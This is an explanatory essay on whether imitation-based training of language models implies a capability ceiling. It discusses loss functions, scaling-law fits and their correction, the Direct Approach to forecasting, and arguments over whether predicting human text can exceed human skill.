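# Capability ceilings for current machine-learning methods and the limits of imitation

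## How current systems learn, and the claim that they will stop short

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the models to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then have them practise on tasks that are scored. Some researchers think this training will reach a limit, where systems may do nearly everything that people already know how to do but still fail at open-ended science and engineering, which require finding the question and the concepts as well as the answer. Much of the disagreement about this claim comes from people having different parts of the training in mind.

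### Learning to predict text

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The average penalty over a text is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the words "She poured the tea into the" turn up many times in the training text. People went on with "cup" half the time, "mug" a quarter of the time and "pot" a quarter of the time. A half-trained model gives "cup" 25%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 50%. With logarithms to base 2, it pays 2 bits whenever the next word is "cup" or "mug" and 1 bit whenever it is "pot", so its average loss is

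0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits.

A model that had the true frequencies would pay

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

No model that sees only those six words can do better, because people vary in what they write next. The quarter of a bit between the two figures is the reducible loss, the part of the error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Training reduces this part by slightly adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) after each batch of text, in the direction that lowers the loss. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t.

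*RLP* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and says it remains dominant because it suits a program that writes from left to right and because models trained this way do well on many other tasks. The scale has changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the stage pretraining and its product a base model.

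Pretraining is imitation in a strict sense, because the loss is lowest when the model produces each continuation exactly as often as people do. The loss has no term for truth or usefulness. If many proofs in the training text contain the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by repeating it.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning closes some of that gap by training the model further, still by prediction, on chosen examples of good answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the usual number of examples at thousands to millions. In distillation, a weaker model learns to copy examples produced by a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites cases where about 1,000 such examples were enough to produce a highly capable model.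 It also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because the stronger model must already exist.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained on people's rankings of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a rule, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. Formally, the model maximises the average of r(o, a), where o is an output sampled from the model, a is the known answer to the question, and r is the checker's score. Pretraining targets come from text that people wrote, whereas here a solution that no person would have written earns full reward if it passes the check.

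| Stage | What supplies the target or the score | Imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of existing text | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen example answers | Yes |
| Distillation | Answers from a stronger model | Yes, of a model |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A network's estimate of what people prefer | No, though human taste sets the score |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | An automatic check | No |

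Imitation and reinforcement learning overlap in practice. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a model already trained by imitation, so the model's first attempts look much like human ones. Some methods also combine the two. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a method in which the model predicts the next segment of an ordinary internet text and receives a reward based on a comparison with the real segment. This method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to match what people have written.

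People confuse these stages in two ways. Some prove a result about pure imitation and apply it to a commercial system that has also been through extensive reinforcement learning. Others conclude from such a system's success that imitation has no limit. Both inferences need a further argument connecting the stages, and leaving it out has become harder to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (everything after the base model) and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

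### What happens when a model runs

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. To produce one token, the model passes its input through a set number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. This is called a forward pass, and it allows only as many sequential steps as there are layers. The model then adds the new token to the input and begins the next pass.

A model can get around the fixed number of steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while a model that reasoned first considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before arriving at the coffee bean. Each written token carries a result from the top layer back to the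 bottom one, which adds steps but passes along little information. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenters disagreed about what chains of thought can achieve but agreed that the upper layers' work must be reduced to a single token before the lower layers can build on it.

A model can also adapt through in-context learning, which doesn't change its weights. If a prompt includes a few translations from an invented language, a good model will often translate the next sentence. In a new conversation without those examples, it can no longer do this. With tool use, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output is added to the model's input. An AI agent is a model running in a loop of this kind, with a goal and often stored notes.

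None of these is a training stage, so none is imitation or reinforcement in itself. A model may have learned to write out its reasoning from human examples, reinforcement learning, or both. When a model uses a program to multiply two large numbers, the program calculates the product without any imitation.

### The claim in its plain form

The claim is that current methods may produce systems that match people across familiar work, but will not produce systems that can do open-ended research. "Current methods" here means everything described so far, with no qualitatively new learning principle added. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says that language models are very good at using concepts already in their training data and bad at inventing and using new ones. He adds that the training data is so vast that a model can do a great deal using only those concepts. That would explain how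 a system could look expert nearly everywhere and still have a ceiling.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed problems in mathematics and science "that require novel insight" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not solve. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so that entry is no longer accurate as written. But a well-posed conjecture already specifies the question and what counts as success, and the sceptics' claim is now mostly about research where these must also be worked out.

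Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that training on text alone will never bring AI to human level. His argument, which Yang Liang reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), compares the data in a model's training text with the data a child takes in through sight. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second coming in through the optic nerve, so sight alone has also given the child roughly 100 terabytes, as much as the largest models train on.

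The sum is right, but it counts raw bytes, so a second spent staring at a wall counts as much as a second of anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that one video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. LeCun's conclusion is also about text alone, while developers already train on images, video and sound. Even if it is true, it does not rule out the wider set of current methods.

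Some kind of doubt about current methods was common among researchers, at least in early 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The result is hard to use here because "scaling" suggests more of the same, and a respondent could doubt that this would be enough while still expecting steady improvements to the same basic methods to produce artificial general intelligence.

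### Earlier claims about limits

Arguments for a ceiling are older than today's systems. In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the published ones in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The group took "current methods" to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and "human level" to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It left out arguments that a machine might lack consciousness or some other inner feature while performing just as well, and it took no position on which arguments were strong.

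Most of the entries concern the methods themselves. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that learning systems need more data than anyone could supply, and that intelligence rests on innate knowledge that nobody knows how to build in. Others thought learning systems could not acquire causal models of the world, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, abstract rules, or common sense. AI Impacts notes that each of these arguments assumes both that human-level intelligence requires the capacity in question and that current methods cannot produce it. A critic could deny either premise without denying the other.

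The remaining entries are based on track records. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, compared AI with gravitational waves, which were detected 99 years after they were predicted, and guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. The list's examples of tasks that had resisted decades of work were open-ended question answering and controlling a robot arm. Seven years later, AI systems have largely solved the first. Progress on the second has been slower, and in early 2026 robots still could not do useful household work.

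Imitation does not appear on the list. The 2019 arguments were mostly that learning systems would lack some ingredient of ordinary competence. The present claim is that these systems can acquire most of that competence but will stop at some level above it. The failure of the older arguments therefore does not refute the present claim, though it is relevant to how much to trust the next confident claim about a limit.

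Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), makes the most of this record, starting with his own part in it. Carlini, a computer security researcher, had been sure around 2021 that next-token prediction would never give coherent text beyond a few paragraphs or lead a model to build an internal picture of the world. He was wrong, and says so. He then lists four lines that a sceptic might still draw, and marks the first three as already partly crossed:

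- Models cannot generalise from a handful of examples. OpenAI's o3 had solved abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense.
- Models cannot do better than their training data. Models trained on the games of weak chess players had played above that level.
- Models cannot reason past a fixed number of steps. Chains of thought had loosened that limit.
- Models cannot produce new knowledge.

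Carlini calls the fourth perhaps the last barrier he can think of. He also finds it very hard to state formally, because "new" so often means an old idea applied to a different problem.

Carlini argues that the limits people propose for language models aren't backed by any law comparable to the physics that stops a tower from reaching the Moon, so "can not" often turns out to mean "currently do not". He asks sceptics to commit in advance to a specific limit and to change their minds if a model exceeds it.

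The record of failed predictions should be discounted somewhat, because Carlini works from memorable cases and does not count the predictions that held. Some predicted limits were also passed because the methods changed. Someone who said in 2021 that plain next-token prediction could not handle long reasoning could fairly claim to have been half right, since developers then added trained chains of thought and reinforcement learning. That defence does not apply to claims about current methods, which include both additions. Optimists have a bad record too. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in the 1970s promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Carlini still suspects that something fundamental will get in the way of continued exponential growth, but says he has no idea what. The history is a reason to distrust any particular limit proposed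 without a mechanism, but it does not show that no limit exists.

### Why the answer matters for AI safety

A ceiling would change forecasts less than people often assume. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a wait that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting more than s years longer. Nine years after the transformer (t = 9), this gives a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within three years and a 50% chance that it comes within nine. If the breakthrough has to be as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years.

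Those figures depend on Alexander's choice of landmarks, and on one breakthrough being enough. Still, Byrnes (2023), a committed sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He expects language models to level off before they transform the world, but warns others who share this view against feeling confident that transformative AI is more than 10 or 20 years away.

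Whether current methods stop short also affects how much of today's safety research would still apply. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance plan as if language models will lead all the way to superintelligence. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first…* roughly sorts their work by how well it would carry over if a different kind of system got there first. Tests of outward behaviour would run on such a system without modification. Tools that break a network's activity into a few interpretable parts might transfer reasonably well. Research on reading a model's chain of thought would transfer poorly, and not at all to a system with no visible reasoning. Even a test that runs may mislead, because a questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might have no predictive value for a system that generalises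 differently. Language models would probably help to build and oversee such a successor, though, so their reliability would matter even if they never became the most dangerous systems.

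## What "capability ceiling" could mean exactly

Carlini asks sceptics to commit to a specific limit, which is harder than it looks. For example, the claim "current methods will never do science" does not specify how much computing the methods may use, what counts as science, or how much help the system may have. Two people who interpret the claim differently can therefore disagree about it even if they agree on all the facts.

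### A definition in four parts

A capability ceiling is a level of performance on a stated class of tasks that a stated class of methods cannot pass within stated resources. To check a claim of this kind, one must also know how people will run the system, so a usable definition has four parts:

- **Methods (M):** what developers may do to build the system.
- **Resources (R):** training data, computation in training and at run time, money, and human help.
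- **Tasks (T):** the work in question, with a rule for scoring it.
- **Elicitation (W):** the ways of drawing out the system's best performance, such as the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of attempts.

The ceiling C(M, R, T, W) is then the highest score on T that any system built with M within R can reach when people run it in any of the ways W. Adding to M, R or W can raise C but never lower it, because every system that could be built before can still be built and run in the same ways. A limit proved for pure imitation therefore does not carry over to systems that also use reinforcement learning and tools.

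People often forget that a model's performance depends on how its abilities are elicited. One wrong answer therefore shows little about the ceiling, as the coffee-bean riddle illustrates. A correct answer can also mislead if it was in the training data.

The number of attempts also matters. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, uses "capability ceiling" for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in three runs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as out of reach if the model fails all of 128 attempts, since its true success rate is then probably below 2.3%. Both rules suit their papers, but neither can establish a ceiling in the sense used here. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Given 1,000 attempts and a program that can identify a correct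 answer, the same model will almost certainly solve the problem.

### Hard cases

A program that types random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a one in 10^2,500 chance of typing a particular 500-token proof. With unlimited computation and a proof checker to pick out the successes, it would still eventually prove every provable statement. Random typing therefore has no ceiling in formal mathematics unless the definition includes a computation budget, and with any budget a real computer could meet, the ceiling is close to zero.

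The program also depends on the checker. Without one, it would output the theory of relativity among countless wrong theories, with no way to tell which was right. In open-ended research, researchers also have to work out what counts as success, so unlimited computation would not be enough to make blind search work.

A language model that calls a proof checker is a more realistic case. Current methods, as defined here, include tool use, so whatever the model and the checker achieve together counts. Mathematicians use computers too, and nobody subtracts the computer's share from their results. Help from a human expert who answers the model's questions belongs under resources, and a claim about what AI can do alone has to set that help at zero.

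A model might also train another model. If it uses the same methods, both training runs count toward the budget. If it instead invents a new learning principle and builds a successor on it, the successor falls outside current methods, but the invention still counts as their achievement because they produced the system that made it. Finding a new learning principle is clearly open-ended research, so this case would refute the sceptics' claim even though the successor works differently.

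What counts as a new principle is partly a matter of judgement. AI Impacts took the phrase "qualitatively new ideas" from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and admits that it did not define current methods precisely. A larger network is clearly not a new principle, but a technique that let a model's weights keep changing usefully over years of work is harder to classify. People could agree on exactly how it worked and still disagree about whether current methods had passed the ceiling. The only way to avoid this is to say in advance whether such techniques would count as new.

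### Absolute limits, affordable limits and inefficiency

Some limits hold no matter how much anyone spends. No program can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) claims more generally that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its scale or architecture. But people can't predict coin tosses either, so an absolute limit supports the sceptics only if human researchers can exceed it.

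Other limits are economic. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) note that a model's loss falls as a power of the resources used, L = A/N^α, with α typically between 0.05 and 0.10. At α = 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. Succi and colleagues accept that there is no wall in the formal sense, since more resources always help, but they call the course "unsustainable". Such a limit can move when chips get cheaper or training methods improve, so a claim about it needs to specify a date or a budget.

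A method can also be merely inefficient, which means that it reaches the level but at a higher cost than some other method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate this from a ceiling with an equation for a model's success rate R after an amount C of reinforcement-learning computation:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

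R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the rate the curve approaches as computation C grows without limit. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the amount of computation that yields half the total gain. A low value of A means a ceiling, while a low B or a high C_mid means slow progress.

When Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to training runs on mathematics problems, A differed between training recipes. In one comparison, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when they used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the model had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the added precision reduced the mismatch. A good part of the apparent ceiling at 0.52 therefore came from rounding, and that figure was the limit of one recipe rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

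It is also hard to tell from a curve whether there is a ceiling at all. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most projects can afford. Before that point, a law with no plateau, in which the success rate rises by the same amount each time computation doubles, fits about as well. Both laws explain more than 99% of the variation on average. (The second can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, but it could hold for as long as anyone is able to pay.)

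### The floor in the scaling law

Pretraining has an equation of its own, and one of its terms looks very much like a ceiling. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. The third comes from limited training on limited data. Together they make up the reducible loss. E is what would remain with an infinite network and infinite data, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text", the unpredictability of what people write. The unit is the nat, which results from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

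The published numbers were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a figure and refitted the equation.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

There were two causes. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to spoil the predictions. The original error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) largely supports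 this with an independent reading of the data, which gave an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. The main practical finding, that developers should increase model size and data in proportion, still held.

The correction changes the estimate of how much is left to learn. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original equation, with β unrounded, gives it a reducible loss of 0.23 nats per token, while the corrected equation gives 0.16, almost a third less.

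Even with a correct fitting procedure, different curves can fit the same data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, looked for other curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. A floor estimated by curve fitting is therefore weak evidence about loss far beyond the range of the data.

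Even if we knew E exactly, it would not be a ceiling on capability, because it is a property of the text. In the example of the tea and the cup, a model at the floor of 1.5 bits predicted the choice as well as any model could. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a law with no constant term, which implies that loss would eventually fall to zero. That is impossible for any text whose next word is uncertain.

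Succi and colleagues discuss the floor but treat it as a defect, as it would be in a numerical solution of a physics equation, where the error should vanish. They argue that including it does not help, since the total loss still falls very slowly at large scale. But the total loss of a nearly perfect predictor would also fall very slowly, because almost all of its remaining loss would be irreducible. The reducible part is therefore the better measure of progress. By the corrected equation, halving it takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, or about 49 times the computation, which is far less than 1,024 times.

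The main obstacle may be data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. At those rates, computation would grow 49-fold in less than three years, while text would take more than sixty years to grow 6.7-fold.

Kim and colleagues therefore asked how low the loss could get with a fixed 200 million training tokens and unlimited computation. With well-chosen settings, the loss of single models approached 3.43 as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered that limit to 3.34, and further tuning lowered it to 3.27. All three figures are extrapolations, but the training data was the same in each case, so at least the first two "floors" came from the training recipe. The fitted E of a real scaling law could also be partly an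 artefact of the training recipe.

Finally, L is a model's average loss when it predicts ordinary text one token at a time. The equation has no term for reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time or tool use, and any of these can change what a system achieves while its pretraining loss stays the same.

### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a model's loss to estimate how much text a judge must read to tell the model from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and their method became known as the Direct Approach.

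An ideal judge knows exactly how probable each token is if a person is writing, and how probable if the model is. The judge starts at even odds and, after each token, multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities. Say the next word is "cup", which people write half the time and the half-trained model a quarter of the time. The odds then move two to one in favour of a person. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and on human text the average amount added per token is

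D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

where p(x) is the human probability of token x and q(x) is the model's. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model's loss is always the entropy of the text plus this divergence. So if E really is the entropy, the reducible loss is exactly the evidence that an average token gives the judge.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence. At a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token, that takes about

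4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens,

or roughly a page. Ten times less reducible loss would give ten times as many tokens. Chinchilla, at 0.16, would give itself away within about 29 tokens, a sentence or two.

Human judges are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal figure of 460 tokens by a "slowdown" factor, which they put very roughly at between 10 and 290. This gives anything from 4,600 to more than 130,000 tokens. They call the result the model's k-performance and illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program must be about as good as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner than that.

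The principle is that "indistinguishability implies competence". The reverse does not hold, since a program can play Go superbly but quite unlike a person. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI produced it, the AI can program, though an AI could also demonstrate this ability in other ways. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the computation needed, but does not show whether another approach would need less.

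The bound is high. By the corrected equation, a reducible loss of 0.01 would take about 5 million times Chinchilla's computation, or 3 × 10^30 arithmetic operations. It would also take some 2,600 trillion training tokens, about a hundred times the number LeCun's comparison gives for the largest models. So even if imitation alone had no absolute limit, it could have a practical one well short of producing a page that an ideal judge couldn't reliably tell from human writing. However, these figures extrapolate the equation far beyond its data, and better training methods would lower them. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the approach, Barnett put his central estimate for transformative AI at 10^30 to 10^35 operations with 2022 methods, and said that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*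 has a milder warning that its outputs are not its makers' overall view.

Another weakness of the method is the direction of the divergence it uses. The training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but a real judge may be reading text written by the model. Suppose a model matches people perfectly except that one token in a thousand is something no person would ever write. Its reducible loss is only 0.001 nats, which suggests that it should pass as human for 4,600 tokens. But the first such token will appear in the model's own writing after about 1,000 tokens. One such token may be enough to ruin a long proof or experiment.

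### Why unrestricted human-level behaviour includes science

A system whose work remained indistinguishable from that of a good research group, however long anyone watched, would have to make discoveries. Good research groups sometimes make them, and a patient judge would eventually notice if the system never did. The claim that current methods will match human behaviour without restriction therefore contradicts the claim that they will never do open-ended science.

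The judge might need years to tell a system from the group it imitates. Suppose that a group makes one recognised discovery every two years on average, at random intervals, and that a system copies everything about the group except its ability to make such discoveries. The group has a 1 in 100 chance of going 9.2 years without a discovery, so the judge would have to wait that long for the lack of discoveries to be 100 times as likely from the system as from the group.

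The missing ability would hardly show up in the loss either. Say the group writes a million tokens a year, and the model's total loss on each discovery is 50 nats higher than a perfect predictor's. Spread over two years of text, that comes to 0.000025 nats per token. The standard error on E in the corrected fit is 0.03, more than a thousand times as large. We therefore can't infer from a steadily falling or flat loss whether the model will gain the ability.

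Barnett used the length of a scientific paper, 3,000 to 10,000 words, as the span over which a model must pass for a scientist. In the comments under his post, one reader doubted that the finished paper was the right measure, since a short equation can take a lot of thought. Another objected that important new papers go beyond the existing distribution of papers, so they are not samples from it. Barnett called this a good point and replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, rather than to copy a distribution. But the mathematics only covers copying a distribution, and it assumes that the statistics of language stay fixed, while science keeps changing what scientists write. A perfect model of all text up to 2026 would pass for a scientist of the past, but it is disputed whether it could pass for one in 2036 if it had the same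 instruments and data as scientists then.

The claim of a ceiling is coherent, then, only if "human-level behaviour" covers less than everything that people do. It could cover only short tasks, or only familiar ones, meaning tasks whose questions, concepts and standards of success are already in the training data. These two restrictions lead to different predictions.

If a system fails only because a task is long, the limit looks more like inefficiency than a ceiling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. This is a simplification, because real models' accuracy changes during a task and they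 sometimes correct their mistakes, but the arithmetic doesn't suggest a level at which progress must stop.

Unfamiliarity would be a more serious obstacle, because it could stop a system at a single short step that needed a concept nobody had written down. This is closer to Byrnes's view. With all four parts filled in, a claim like his might be that no system built by current methods will do open-ended research as well as competent scientists, even if it equals them on everything familiar. The claim would cover every way we know of running such a system without human help, with any amount of data and computing that anyone could pay for in the next 20 years.

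## Does predicting human text cap a model at human ability?

The simplest argument for a ceiling uses no mathematics and no experiments. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, put it to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, by suggesting that next-token prediction might let models match people but never surpass them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People wrote the training text.
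2. Training rewards a model only for predicting that text.
3. Predicting what a person wrote never takes more skill than the person had.
4. A model does not acquire skills that training never rewards.

If all four hold, a model trained by prediction alone will not become more skilled than people. Cleo Nardo rejects the argument in a blog post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, but first gives two examples in its favour. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus or how to prove the hardest theorems, so human text contains neither the genome nor the proofs, and a model doesn't have to produce them to predict that text.

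The second premise holds for imitation but not for reinforcement learning, and even for imitation the cap would be high. A reader of Nardo's post observed that human experts specialise, so a model that equalled each of them in their own field would be far more capable than any single person.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputed the third premise. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. Anyone with a computer can write a line of this list by choosing two 300-digit primes and multiplying them. But a model predicts text from left to right, and the product comes first, so the model has to factor it to predict the primes well. Nobody has published a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. A model that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over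 all the 300-digit primes, which gives it a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first one. A model that could factor it would have a loss of 1 bit, because it wouldn't know which of the two primes comes first.

The product determines the primes, so almost all of those 1,000 bits count as reducible loss. The "perfect predictor" in that definition has unlimited computation, and some of what it could predict may be impossible to predict with any machine we could build.

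Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns a text into a short string that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Making up a realistic pair of hash and text is easy, because one can write the text first. Predicting the text from the hash means breaking the function. Yudkowsky's other cases are more ordinary:

- The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it.
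- A person who makes a mistake needs no insight into it, whereas a predictor has to work out which mistake this person will make.
- An author may spend hours or days on a passage that the model has to predict with one forward pass per token.

Nardo's reply bears more on the first premise. People typed the text, but something other than the typist determined much of its content. If the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, a model can lower its loss by learning to play at Stockfish's level. A person could then use the model as a chess program by telling it that two Stockfish engines are playing and making the moves it predicts. Nardo claims only that human authorship would not prevent a language model from learning this. The network may still be unable to implement a good chess engine.

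### How people do at the model's task

Language models predict the next token of web text better than people do, which suggests that the task can take more than human skill. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of ordinary web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the average.

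Some of the gap comes from the odd way models split words into tokens, since it shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly. Similarly, the smallest model predicted tokens better than everyone tested but wrote much worse than they did. Training had already made models better than people at predicting the next token, but not at the tasks people care about.

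Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Yudkowsky's results-section example in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 recent abstracts, made a copy of each with the findings changed, and asked neuroscientists and language models to pick the original. Neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and those who rated themselves most expert on the item were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The models did much worse when they saw only the changed sentences, without the background and methods, which counts against the possibility that they had merely spotted clumsy editing. Checks found no memorised abstracts.

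Picking between two findings is much easier than predicting what an experiment will show. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction tasks from physics, chemistry and biology, some of which ask for a number or an explanation. Models from late 2025 and earlier got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%, so the best models did only slightly better than the experts and others did worse.

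### What a limited learner picks up

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought much of his reasoning was wrong. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of these models is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also predict what comes in through the senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson had to model what detectors would record from vast numbers of particle collisions. Predicting either text or sensory input perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. We therefore can't infer which of the two learners will end up more capable from how hard it is to do its task perfectly.

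Kulveit argues that what matters is how a learner uses its limited computation. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the impossibility of that task is no evidence of how able they are. The same reasoning weakens the example of predicted mistakes. A model would waste computation trying to foresee random human errors. The way to predict systematic errors with the least computation is often to copy the faulty reasoning that produces them, in which case a model trained to predict the errors learns to make them.

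Paul Christiano illustrated the point with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time by chance, without learning anything about codebreaking. Similarly, a language model may incur 1,000 bits of loss on the list of primes, but because such lines are rare, its average loss hardly changes. Training does reward superhuman skill in these cases, but the reward can be tiny, and there may be no series of small improvements that leads to that skill.

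Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting it. One can ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second way gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps people take, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. In 2023, Christiano thought each way was better in some respects. He agreed that a good enough predictor would eventually be much smarter than a human, but expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

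A model that relies on steps copied from people may get stuck where those steps run out, a limit that doesn't apply to knowledge the model worked out for itself. The evidence is mixed. Chains of thought help a great deal, and early ones were largely copied from people. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text did about as well on the neuroscience test as models trained on normal text. People don't reason by reading papers backwards, so this particular skill probably doesn't depend on replaying a human train of thought.

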